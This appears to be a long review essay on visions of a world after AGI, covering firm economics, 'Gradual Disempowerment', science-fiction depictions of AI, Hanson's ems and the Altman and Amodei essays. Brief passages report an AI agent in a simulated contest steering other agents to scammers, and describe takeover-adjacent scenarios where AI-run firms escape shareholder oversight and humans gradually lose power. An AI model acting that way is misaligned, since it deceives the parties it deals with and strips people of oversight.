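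Several economists and bloggers replied to the essay. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates the claim that labour's share goes to zero from the claim that only a global tax on capital can then limit inequality. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economists in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated without realising it.

In a comment on the essay, a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) made a more basic criticism, questioning whether the owners will be human at all. Rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, which AI systems would understand better than people do. People might then keep buying the wrong assets until their share of total capital was close to zero.

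*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt this. Competition may force an owner to let AI run a business without supervision, but the owner could still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn an income, people could tax it. This holds as long as the AI serves its owner faithfully and a court would side with the owner if it didn't. Property rights therefore still depend on who controls the state.

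### Firms without people

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained why firms exist when people could buy whatever they need on the market. Using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing terms and checking the work, but so does managing employees. A firm grows until doing one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task on the market.

Suppose a company would spend $50 a job, on top of the fee, to find and check an outside translator, but only $30 to manage one on staff. It will employ one. If AI cuts the outside cost to $1 and the management cost to $5, the company will buy its translations outside and shrink. If AI instead cuts the outside cost to $5 and the management cost to $1, the company will do more work in-house and grow. Kulveit argues that AI could greatly reduce both costs, so we can't tell whether firms would grow, shrink or become something we would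 hardly call firms.

Market costs might even rise. In a simulated business contest run by the company Andon Labs, other AI agents asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recommend good suppliers, and it gave them the contact details of scammers. This was only one contest, but companies that traded with such agents would have to do a lot of checking.

Patel expects costs inside the firm to fall further. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee about 200,000 employees himself, so he depends on managers and filtered reports. An AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central copy would absorb what all the others had learned. Patel thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing power for this one AI executive.

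Patel thinks firms would become much larger, but he doesn't conclude that a single one would take over the economy. Borrowing an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen, he says that a company's internal plans can drift from reality unless something outside tests them, and that profit and loss provide the test. This gives him a reason to keep both money and competition in his imagined economy. He is only 25% sure that his picture roughly describes how such firms would work.

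Much of this company is new, so the familiar parts stand out. With millions of hours of thinking time, the AI executive considers buying eBay to compete with Amazon, and how the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, would react. Patel may simply have used names his readers know. But if Google could run copies of the world's best engineers and managers, it would have little need for eBay's staff. Patel would probably answer that Google wants eBay's data and know-how, since he expects these to become more valuable once labour is easy to copy.

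He examines shareholders more closely than regulators. Shareholders would have the same legal position and know about as much as they do now, but the AI running their company would know nearly everything about it. They already struggle to tell whether managers are serving shareholders or themselves, and with an AI in charge they would have much less chance of finding out.

### States that don't need their citizens' work

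States have practical reasons to care about their citizens, who pay taxes on their wages, staff government offices and the army, and can strike or revolt. Kulveit and colleagues argue in "Gradual Disempowerment" that AI could weaken all these reasons at about the same time. People might gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. *Position*, a version of the argument presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. Such a state would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented.

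Oil states are the nearest precedent, and many of them have done less for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies. Laine's hopeful comparison is Norway, where oil income benefits nearly everyone. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norway still needed its people as officials, soldiers and workers, and a state with AGI might not.

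Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even then. People can have power because production needs them or because they can do serious damage, and AI might give more people the ability to do such damage, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. Trammell and Patel hope societies could find a less dangerous way to keep power widely shared, just as going to the gym was the sensible response when work stopped keeping people fit. The same critic who doubted human ownership replies that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state run on machines. If citizens could threaten the state, its rulers would have a reason to want fewer of them or to control them more closely.

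The exercise comparison is also weaker than it looks, because anyone can decide to go to the gym, while citizens who have lost their bargaining power can only get new protections if those who still have it agree. That makes it important to create any such protections early, while governments still depend on people's work.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that most people could lose power in this way, but probably not everyone. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could coordinate, and they would have AI advisers to warn them of the danger. The post's guess is that, if AI does what its users intend, a very small group is ten times more likely to end up in control than humanity as a whole is to lose it. For most citizens the difference might not matter much. The post's main argument could fail if people came to prefer AI that flatters them, stopped wanting to hear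 the truth and came to think it fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own projects.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the critics' own scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. But progress in AI depends on chip factories, power stations and international trade, which all need considerable political order. Millions of people who had lost their incomes and influence might disrupt that order long before disempowerment was complete.

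Many depictions avoid these problems by having governments tax AI and pay everyone an income. Restrepo mentions this as one possibility, along with treating computing power as a public resource. Trammell and Patel show why the tax could be hard to collect. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into the second after the first raises its tax. At a return of 5% a year, the second country has twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade. At 100% a year, which they think possible in an automated economy, this takes a year at most. Factories that need no workers could also move to almost any country, or out to sea. A government that taxes AI when others don't could therefore lose much of its tax base before the next election, so an author who relies on such a tax also has to explain how governments agreed to levy it together.

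## Why ordinary humans remain the main characters

Economists who model the world after AGI often assume that only humans consume. Novelists and screenwriters similarly tend to let humans make the decisions. In many stories set centuries from now, people cross the galaxy and talk to thinking machines, but the characters who make the important choices still have bodies and feelings much like ours.

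*Star Trek*, the American television series that began in 1966, is the best-known case, and its producers kept the people familiar on purpose. In their 1967 guide for writers, quoted in Hulsey (2026), they advised testing a scene by imagining it in *Gunsmoke*, a western, or *Naked City*, a police drama, because people who weren't believable there wouldn't be believable on a starship. In another passage, quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Boldly going to Houghton* (2013), they said Captain Kirk wouldn't hug a female crew member in a moment of danger because the commander of a real navy cruiser wouldn't.

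In *Star Trek*, people's values have changed. According to Forgotten Trek's *Visions of the Future*, Jon Povill, who worked on a planned sequel in the 1970s, argued that people of the twenty-third century would have outgrown greed and fear and would care little about possessions. Their bodies and minds would still be much like ours, although the ship's doctor lives to at least 137.

In the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, machines have already taken over the running of society. The Culture, as Banks (1994), in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, describes it, is a civilisation formed by seven or eight humanoid species. Its most powerful AIs, the Minds, run the starships and the huge artificial habitats where most people live. A ship doesn't need its human inhabitants, whose status Banks puts "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Culture people live for nearly four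 centuries, can change sex and can release drugs into their own blood at will. But most of them still look human, and most of the novels follow humanoids. (*Excession*, which consists largely of conversations between Minds, is an exception.)

Banks explains why people in his Culture novels have familiar bodies. The Culture has had long periods when people lived mostly in virtual worlds or altered their bodies drastically, and the novels take place after a return, probably temporary, to a more classical form. This makes the familiar bodies consistent with the rest of his world, but Banks still chose to set his stories in the period when people look most like his readers.

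Other writers have done without ordinary humans. Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) covers two billion years and eighteen human species, of which we are the first. The third species creates the fourth, enormous brains housed in buildings, which take over and later design the fifth. Members of the last species, who live on Neptune, can join their minds into one. Stapledon managed this by writing an imaginary history with hardly any individual characters.

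Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) opens in 2975, when humanity has split into three groups (Yee, 2000). Some people keep biological bodies, some have moved into humanoid robots, and others live as software in communities called polises. The main characters are software, but they still have names, friendships and a human motive, curiosity, which they feel more strongly than most people do. A critic in Locus' *Roundtable on Greg Egan* (2012) compares them to mountain climbers, who are recognisably human even though most humans are nothing like them.

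### Someone to follow

The usual explanation for human heroes is that audiences need someone to identify with. *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) argues that science fiction is drama for a human audience and often makes AI human-like so that the drama works.

Film and television also have practical reasons to rely on human actors. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Gendered AI* (2019) points out that one line of dialogue can establish that an actor is playing a robot, which costs far less than a puppet or special effects. Viewers also read feelings easily from a human face. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is frightening partly because its unblinking eye shows no feelings.

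Writers may need a familiar character as much as their audiences do. Banks told Roberts (2014) that to write convincingly about people who do extreme things, he had to imagine somebody he could identify with.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly what writers and critics believe about audiences. None of it compares audience responses to the same story with a human hero and with a strange one. The explanation also can't cover every case, because humans also stay at the centre of economic models, which have no heroes.

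### Minds the author can't match

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that writers can't portray a mind far more capable than their own. They can still describe what such a mind achieves and show a little of its conversation, as Banks does with the Minds. A Mind can manage a habitat with tens of billions of inhabitants, but on the page it mostly chats, jokes and gives itself a name such as *Experiencing a Significant Gravitas Shortfall*.

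The difficulty shows when the plot depends on a Mind's judgement. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* observes that the Minds in charge of secret operations are surprised fairly often. In *Look to Windward*, their attempt to reform another society's caste system starts a civil war that kills billions. The essay suggests that either Banks was careless or even a Mind can't predict how people will behave in a conflict. Banks told Roberts that the war shows nobody gets it right every time, even with very good statistics. That may be true of the Minds, but Banks would have needed some such failure anyway, because he would have no plot if their plans always worked.

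This difficulty gives authors a reason to keep the most capable minds in the background and tell the story through people. It doesn't explain why so many simple robots, which authors can easily understand, have two arms and a face.

### Giving intelligence a human shape

Ward's group, whose experiments showed how much people borrow from known animals when they imagine new ones, also studied what makes an imagined alien look human. In research published in 2000, college students listed the attributes that distinguish humans from other animals, rated how central each was to being human, and listed animals that have them. Other students then drew and described extraterrestrials, sometimes after the researchers specified an attribute the creature must have.

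The students gave the creature a more human form when the researchers specified an attribute central to the idea of a human (intelligence, emotional complexity or opposable thumbs) than when they specified a less central attribute or none. An attribute's centrality mattered more than how easily it brought humans to mind or how easily the idea of a human brought it to mind.

Thumbs unsurprisingly led to human-looking creatures, since a thumb needs a hand. But intelligence and complex emotion don't require two legs and an upright body. The students seem to have associated these qualities with humans and added the rest of the human form.

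Skeptic's *Family Resemblance* argues that intelligent aliens may look more familiar than film monsters do, because chemistry and physics limit what evolution can build. In Scientific American, Michael Shermer doubts that evolution reliably produces clever, upright toolmakers. He argues that if it did, they should have evolved more than once on Earth, yet Neanderthals had Europe to themselves for hundreds of thousands of years without comparable technological progress.

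Whoever is right about aliens, the argument doesn't carry over to AI. Engineers choose a robot's body, and software can work without one. It may make sense to build some robots in human shape, because stairs, doors and tools suit human bodies, but that doesn't apply to an AI that manages a power grid.

The experiment measured bodies, but a depiction of the future depends more on motives. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky argues that we also give other minds human feelings. The only minds our ancestors had to understand in detail worked much like their own, so people evolved to predict others by imagining themselves in the other person's place. He bets that the next fictional alien or AI to get angry will show it with a human expression.

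One large study of fiction complicates this claim. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) used a language model to label the reasons for bad decisions by AIs and robots in 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction. The most common reasons were misinterpreting instructions (14.8%), utilitarian calculation (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1% and emotional attachment for only 0.2%. If the labels are right, fictional machines make bad decisions because of bad reasoning much more often than because of human passions. However, the labels are rough. For example, "lacks empathy" and "lack of empathy" appear as separate reasons. The results also don't cover why the same characters behave well.

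### One body, one name, one self

Most AI characters, even those with strange motives, have a human kind of identity, with one body, one name and one continuous life. But people could copy and merge AI systems, as in Patel's automated firm. They could also pause one for a year or restore last week's version.

A 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, "The Measure of a Man", comes close to the alternative. A scientist wants to take apart Data, an android officer, to learn how to build many more like him. Data refuses, and a hearing decides that he has the right to choose. The characters discuss what it would mean to make thousands of Datas, but the plot is about whether one individual can be forced to give up his life.

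Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) provide the best count of such features in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. With help from seven experts from Japan's association of science fiction writers, they chose 115 fictional AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. Nearly all the works were Japanese or American, and 93 were first published as novels. The researchers scored each AI from 0 to 1 on qualities such as human shape and network connection, then used a statistical method to sort the AIs into four groups.

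| Group | Number of AIs | Human shape | Acts as part of a crowd | Connected to a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like characters | 46 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| "Buddies", such as thinking vehicles | 26 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Infrastructure, such as Skynet in *The Terminator* | 25 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Simple machines | 18 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The human-like group was the largest, at 40% of the sample, and its members almost never acted as a crowd or belonged to a network. Their most common task was housework. The buddies look nothing like people, but they are also separate individuals.

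The infrastructure group is newer. All its members date from 1970 or later, and it outnumbers the human-like group 11 to 7 among works published after 1995. Authors began to imagine networked AI once real networks existed. These AIs still seldom act as crowds, so writers seem to have accepted the idea of connected AI more readily than the idea of copied AI.

These figures don't measure how common human-like AI is in fiction as a whole, because the experts looked for variety and influence, and when several AIs were similar they took the original. That probably made human-like characters rarer in the sample than in fiction generally.

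Sci-fi Interfaces looked at 327 AI characters in films and television from 1927 to 2018. For every female character there were roughly two male ones and 0.75 with no gender or another gender, so about 80% were recognisably male or female. Among those that had only a voice or a pronoun to mark their gender, males outnumbered females five to one. One person labelled the characters, who came mostly from well-known titles, but the pattern is large enough that it would hold even if many of the labels were wrong. A program doesn't need a gender, but the makers of these characters gave most of them one, perhaps without thinking about it.

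### *The Age of Em*

Robin Hanson recommends working out the practical details of distant futures, and he does so at length in *The Age of Em* (2016). He removes biological humans from the centre of the story but keeps human minds there. The book is therefore a useful test of whether an author can keep a familiar feature for good reasons.

Hanson assumes that, before anyone builds AGI in another way, researchers learn to scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. The resulting emulation, or "em", has the memories and personality of the person scanned. He then uses standard ideas from economics, physics and other fields to work out what would follow. When several answers are possible, he generally picks the one that seems most likely and builds on it. He presents the result as what would probably happen without large-scale coordination to prevent it, whether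 or not anyone would like it.

Many of his conclusions follow from ems being cheap to copy. Wages fall to about the cost of running one more copy. Employers prefer the most productive minds, so most ems are copies of a few hundred people. Many copies are made for a single task lasting a few hours, then end or retire. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, and the economy doubles every month or so. Biological humans live off their investments, far from the em cities.

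Hanson's depiction of ems, or emulated human brains, gives up the idea of one body and one life more thoroughly than most. Yet his ems fall in love, gossip, make friends at work and need rest. He keeps these traits because he thinks engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, much as they can run an old program on a new machine without being able to rewrite it. They might make small adjustments, but they couldn't redesign the mind. Readers can test this argument, so Hanson isn't simply carrying human psychology over out of habit.

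Some critics think Hanson's own assumptions would make ems less human than he expects. Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, thought that people would choose unusually docile minds to copy. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, noted in a 2016 review that Hanson plays up the resemblance between ems and modern people. Alexander contrasted this with a darker possibility, in which economic growth becomes an end in itself and no longer serves anyone recognisably human.

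Speed makes the problem harder. An em running a thousand times faster than a person would live through a thousand years in one calendar year, which seems long enough to learn a good deal about redesigning minds. Hanson partly accepts this. He expects the age of ems to last only a calendar year or two before something else replaces it, and he doesn't claim to know what.

The starting assumption, that brain emulation will arrive before other kinds of AGI, now looks doubtful as well. AI trained on data has advanced a great deal since 2016, while brain emulation remains far off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, but that brain has only about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain, and a wiring map is not yet a working emulation. If another kind of AGI comes first, Hanson's argument gives no reason to expect that it will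 gossip or fall in love.

Hanson also chose emulations partly because we know so much about humans. He can use existing social science to describe ems, but there is much less research to draw on for an artificial mind built in some other way. That is a sensible reason to study ems, though it doesn't make them more likely. A reader who finds the em world more convincing than other accounts of AGI may be responding to how much detail Hanson could give.

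### A forecast or a wish

An author may also keep humans at the centre because they think that future is worth wanting. Banks told Roberts that the Culture represents a place we might hope to reach once we have dealt with our stupidities, and he doubted that humans as they are could get there. His humans have everything they want except the feeling of being useful, so some of them help other civilisations. Most choose to die after a few centuries because they think death gives life its shape. Someone who shares these values can want such a future without claiming that it will happen.

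In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers how much of human life would still have a point in a "solved world", where machines can do every practical task better than people. He assumes that people have developed superintelligence safely and govern it well. People would lose paid work, and other activities could also lose their purpose. If a pill keeps people fit, they have no practical reason to exercise. If a robot cares for children better than their parents can, parents may wonder whether they should leave their children to it.

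Bostrom finds several things that could still make life worth living. People could enjoy pleasure and beauty, do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. Some purposes would also come from other people. If a friend wants you in particular to sing at her wedding, a machine that sings better can't do it for you. Such purposes give humans a role that doesn't depend on being the most capable minds, which is a better reason to keep them in the story than the assumption that somebody has to command the ship.

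But people in a solved world could also change themselves. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human lives and abilities, see no reason to treat present human nature as the best available. Bostrom argued in his 2008 essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" that much greater powers of thought and feeling could be good for us by standards we already hold. Someone who loves music, for example, might value being able to hear far more in it. On this view, people may prefer a human future only because the alternatives are hard to imagine.

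It is hard to know whether the person who changes would still be there to benefit. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) quotes a passage from Egan's *Permutation City* about where the line falls between radical self-transformation and death. The question is less pressing when change is gradual, since a child also becomes a very different adult and we don't think the child has died. But a child's development follows a known course, while an adult choosing a new kind of mind might have no way to judge the result beforehand.

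Others reject the transhumanist ideal itself. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that Bostrom's earlier work overvalues intelligence and makes technological enhancement a moral imperative. This criticism suggests that a future full of enhanced minds can express its author's wishes just as much as one full of starship captains.

People's wishes can still be evidence in a forecast if they have the power to act on them. If most people want to remain recognisably human, and they control what AI does, many of them probably will. That forecast depends on people keeping control. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, they don't need to, because the Minds, the AIs that run the society, like having humans around. Banks could simply give the Minds that preference, but a forecast would need evidence that real AIs would share it.

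## Silicon Valley and Western assumptions in visions of AI futures

Banks's Culture also appears at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay on what could go right with powerful AI. The essay discusses Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a visitor from the Culture beats the emperor of a brutal society at that society's own game. Amodei takes the story to show that fairness, cooperation and autonomy tend to win. Because he runs Anthropic, his hopes can affect what engineers build and what governments expect.

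Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and politics, call a vision of this kind a sociotechnical imaginary, meaning a desirable future, reached through science and technology, that a group shares, institutions back and people perform in public. In 2009 they compared visions of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, each of which included a view of who should be in charge. American officials presented the state as a regulator that kept a dangerous technology contained, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a way for the nation to develop.

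### How one future comes to look like the only one

An imaginary, or shared vision of the future, is most powerful when people stop noticing that it is one possibility among several. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) writes that for AI, this would mean nobody suggests slower development or putting different institutions in charge. Jasanoff and Kim first developed the concept of imaginaries for states, and Barkett applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks the difference matters because companies, unlike elected governments, don't have to answer to the public for their visions.

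Promises about a technology attract investors and researchers, who then make the technology more likely. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that vague promises last longest. A company that promises a new kind of insulin can visibly fail, but one that promises to transform civilisation at some unstated date can change the details and keep raising money. This suits venture capitalists, who hope for huge returns from young firms that may lose money for years. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much investment came from promises rather than working products.

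In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay, O'Sullivan argues that treating "alignment" (making AI systems do what people want) as the central problem assumes both that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical, not political. He says young researchers follow money and prestige into the same few topics, so other kinds of AI get less attention. He also points out that since the mid-twentieth century, people have been promising that human-level AI will arrive within a couple of decades.

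That record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a forecast can fail for seventy years and then come true. O'Sullivan also treats the companies' warnings about AI as a strategy for power and profit, but doesn't test whether some of the people issuing them believe what they say.

The press can make a vision sound more certain than its author did. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), published on September 23, Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)" but might take longer. The next day, Fortune published Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*. The headline included "could", but it added "just" and left out that superintelligence might take longer.

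### Two essays from the autumn of 2024

Barkett compares Altman's essay with Amodei's, which is about ten times as long and came out a few weeks later. Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, but Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both essays.

| Move | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Stand apart from the hype, then make sweeping predictions | Admits that the challenges are serious, then turns to the "tremendous" upside | Criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the end of most disease |
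| Make AGI look like the next stage of history | The Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages lead to the Intelligence Age | AI takes humanity faster to where it was already going |
| Admit a problem without changing the conclusion | Jobs will change, but people won't run out of things to do | Lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, then predicts radical progress anyway |
| Make the firm seem necessary without presenting it as a business | "We" can mean either humanity or the firm | Anthropic hardly appears |

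The second move is easy to find in both essays. Altman sums up the history of AI as "deep learning worked", leaving out the companies and investors who chose to bet on it.

The first move, rejecting the role of prophet, is much clearer in Amodei's essay than in Altman's. In the passage Barkett quotes, Altman admits that the future "will not be an entirely positive story" but doesn't reject that role. Barkett calls this Altman's only concession to risk, but Altman also warns that if people don't build enough infrastructure, wars will be fought over AI and it will mostly serve the rich. His remedy is more chips and energy, which a company like OpenAI also needs, so this warning arguably supports Barkett's broader point.

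Amodei gives four reasons for usually saying little about the benefits of AI. He thinks he can do more good by discussing risks, which people can still change. He doesn't want to sound like a propagandist. He dislikes hearing company leaders talk as if they alone will bring about the future. He also wants to avoid "sci-fi" baggage, such as uploaded minds, space travel and a cyberpunk mood. He says this baggage makes people take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

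Barkett replies that Amodei objects only to how radical futures are presented, because Amodei's own predictions are just as radical. This is partly right, since Amodei says the issue isn't whether the technologies are possible. But his complaint about unstated assumptions concerns content as well as tone. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that, outside science fiction, few people try to imagine the future on such a large scale.

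An author who avoids science fiction can still borrow assumptions from the present. Amodei imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" guiding poor countries towards growth. He changes who holds these jobs but keeps the institutions, much as Ward's students gave limbless aliens a hammer with a mouthpiece.

Amodei's best-known idea is the "compressed 21st century", in which AI brings 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He reasons that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and they could have made many of them sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that a shortage of talent is holding biology back and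 that AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold.

Barkett says that numbers like these make a guess look like a calculation, and that Amodei's opening caution does nothing to narrow the claims that follow. But Amodei does limit his claims. He leaves out mind uploading because he doubts it will arrive within ten years, and he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year. He also guesses that only about half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

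"Eternal 1991" is Amodei's name for a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. It refers to Francis Fukuyama's claim, around the end of the Cold War, that liberal democracy had finally won. Barkett describes it as a permanent triumph that AGI would guarantee, but Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself, and he calls democracy's triumph "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He thinks it would take a coalition of democracies that secured the chip supply, kept chips from its rivals and shared the benefits of AI with countries that joined.

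Barkett has better evidence in the closing pages of Amodei's essay. Amodei argues there that simple intuitions about fairness and autonomy eventually lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, and that humanity was already moving that way, at least as a statistical tendency.

Barkett acknowledges that his study relies on his own interpretation of two texts and includes no data on how audiences responded. He thinks the firms' position draws both leaders towards the same kind of vision, but he accepts that imitation or shared commercial pressure may explain part of the resemblance. He also notes that there is no similar firm with a different vision to compare them with.

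The fourth move is also hard to disprove, because praising a company promotes it, and Barkett reads an author who hardly mentions his company as making it seem indispensable. A second reader who didn't know the theory could sort passages from these and other essays, including some from other years, to see whether the same moves turn up. In January 2026 Amodei published a sequel about the dangers of AI, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says he wrote to jar people and start a public debate.

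### Who acts, who votes and who chooses

Critics often say that AI leaders see founders and firms as the agents of history. Altman's and Amodei's essays suggest this view through the roles they give different groups, though neither states it directly. Altman writes that "humanity discovered an algorithm", and Amodei calls it dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world. But in Amodei's plan for democracy, AI companies work closely with democratic governments. Poor countries mostly receive help, and he wonders how to get their governments to adopt AI economic planners while respecting self-determination. Barkett observes that people in developing countries are the most prominent beneficiaries of both visions but have no part in writing them.

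Amodei measures developing countries' success by how far they catch up with richer ones. In his "dream scenario", their economies grow by 20% a year, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's current income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person, 20% growth would give roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, if the population didn't grow. Most people would welcome that much growth, but a catch-up target leaves open what people in Lagos or Nairobi would want from AI if they set the goals themselves.

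Amodei argues for liberal democracy as the political goal rather than simply carrying it over from the present. He expects better health, education and mental health to strengthen it, and he thinks free information weakens dictators. But his historical evidence comes from societies whose governments needed people's work and taxes. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) argues that AGI could remove that need. Prosperity might then strengthen democracy much less than it did in the past.

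Amodei also skips some steps in his moral argument for democracy. People can agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases and that punishments should be consistent without agreeing on competitive elections. A society might value fairness and cooperation and still give more authority to elders, religious courts or a ruling party. Amodei may be right that democracy serves these values best, but to show that, he would need to compare it with such alternatives.

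Individual choice is also central to how Amodei thinks about welfare. Under "biological freedom", people would control their weight, appearance and reproduction, and could choose what to become. He worries about people who opt out of such technologies, and compares them to the anti-vaccine movement and the Luddites. He wouldn't force anyone to use the technologies, but he expects most people to adopt them eventually, and he doesn't discuss whether a community might have good reasons to refuse.

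Some Indigenous organisations start from the community's consent. O'Sullivan cites the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga in Aotearoa (New Zealand), which hold that data projects must be accountable to a people's relationships, history and obligations. Suppose a company wants DNA from a small community to train a medical AI. If only individual choice counts, the company needs just each donor's consent. But a donor's DNA also reveals information about relatives who refused, so under collective consent the community must agree as well.

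Collective consent has its own difficulties, since somebody has to speak for the community and some members may disagree. But an author who imagines a post-AGI world in which everyone chooses freely has sided with individual consent, perhaps without realizing there was an alternative.

### White robots and English-speaking machines

Other defaults are harder to find in an essay because nobody states them. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argued in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020) that people in English-speaking countries mostly portray AI as white. They took examples from humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock images, and film and television. Many robots have white plastic bodies with European features, and white actors play most androids on screen.

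Cave and Dihal offered three explanations for portrayals of AI as white. In societies where white people are the majority and hold most power, designers may treat whiteness as the normal way to be human. Racist traditions also associate intelligence, professional work and power with white people, so a machine with these qualities is portrayed as white. Finally, stories about white machine servants let a white audience imagine a life of leisure without any people of colour in it, even as workers.

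The first explanation fits the research on structured imagination, because a designer who starts from the first person they think of will also copy that person's race. The other two are stronger claims about prejudice and fantasy, and examples alone can't establish them. White plastic is weak evidence by itself, since refrigerators and medical equipment are often white too. Faces, voices and casting are better evidence. A count across many works, like the count of AI characters' gender described earlier, would show how strong the pattern is.

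Image and text generators can repeat such defaults. *Stable Bias* (2023), by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, found that three image generators all over-represented white people and men in pictures of people in various jobs. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave a language model questions from the World Values Survey, which records people's values in many countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in Western countries, and were less similar to those of a country's people the more its culture differed from that of the United States.

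These tests used models that are now old, and developers can change the defaults. In February 2024, Google's Gemini overcorrected and produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google temporarily stopped it from generating images of people. The tests also concerned present-day jobs and values. To learn whether generators apply the same defaults when depicting the future, researchers could ask them in several languages to describe an ordinary day in 2060, then count how often different kinds of names, homes, families and laws appear.

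### Stories that start somewhere else

*Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Cave and Dihal, examines how people in different parts of the world have pictured intelligent machines. Comparing a familiar plot with older stories from outside the West helps show which parts of it are necessary.

The *Liezi*, a Chinese Daoist classic, tells of a craftsman called Yan Shi who presents King Mu with an artificial performer. It sings and dances so well that the king takes it for a man, until it winks at his concubines. The furious king is about to have Yan Shi executed, so the craftsman takes the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The story ends with the king marveling that human skill can match nature's. The danger to Yan Shi comes from a ruler rather than from his creation, whereas in Western stories such as *Frankenstein* the creature often turns on its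 maker.

Japan usually serves as the example of a country that sees robots as friends, but that description fits only some of its famous robot characters. The hero of Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*, which began in the 1950s, is a robot boy, and some writers trace such characters to Shinto, in which objects can have spirits. But Astro Boy's creator builds him to replace a dead son and then sells him to a circus, and many of the stories concern prejudice against robots. Japanese artists have also imagined frightening machines.

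In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask how people should relate to AI. They suggest that AI could belong to a circle of relationships that already includes animals, rivers and stones, with duties on both sides. Most of the visions discussed so far treat AI as a tool, a worker or a rival. An author who imagined AI as kin would have to ask what people owe to it and to the land that supplies its materials, not only who owns the machines. The essay doesn't claim to predict what AI will be like.

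### Hopes in different countries

Barkett says that publics in the global South tend to favour precaution, fairness and local control over the optimism of the two essays. He gives no figures, and attitudes seem more mixed in surveys. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

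Ipsos surveyed people online, and its respondents in countries such as China and Indonesia are more urban and better educated than the general population, which may explain part of the gap. But the Pew Research Center also found large differences in 2025, when half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. South Korea is a rich democracy, so neither wealth nor democracy accounts for the pattern.

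These questions are about AI in general, mostly as people know it today. Someone in Jakarta may like translation software and still reject a future in which foreign companies run the economy. The surveys show that enthusiasm for AI isn't limited to Silicon Valley. To learn which futures people want, researchers would have to ask about work, family and government after AGI.

### When influence is a reason

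A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. If they also decide how those systems behave, their values will probably have a large influence on the future. An author who gives a post-AGI world Californian habits may therefore be making a sound forecast.

The developers of a technology don't necessarily decide how people use it, though. Amodei mentions how quickly mobile phones spread through sub-Saharan Africa. Kenyans also began using them to send and store money through M-Pesa, years before most people in rich countries paid by phone. Anyone who bases a forecast on developers' influence should explain how that influence reaches daily life, and whether users, governments or later developers could change it.

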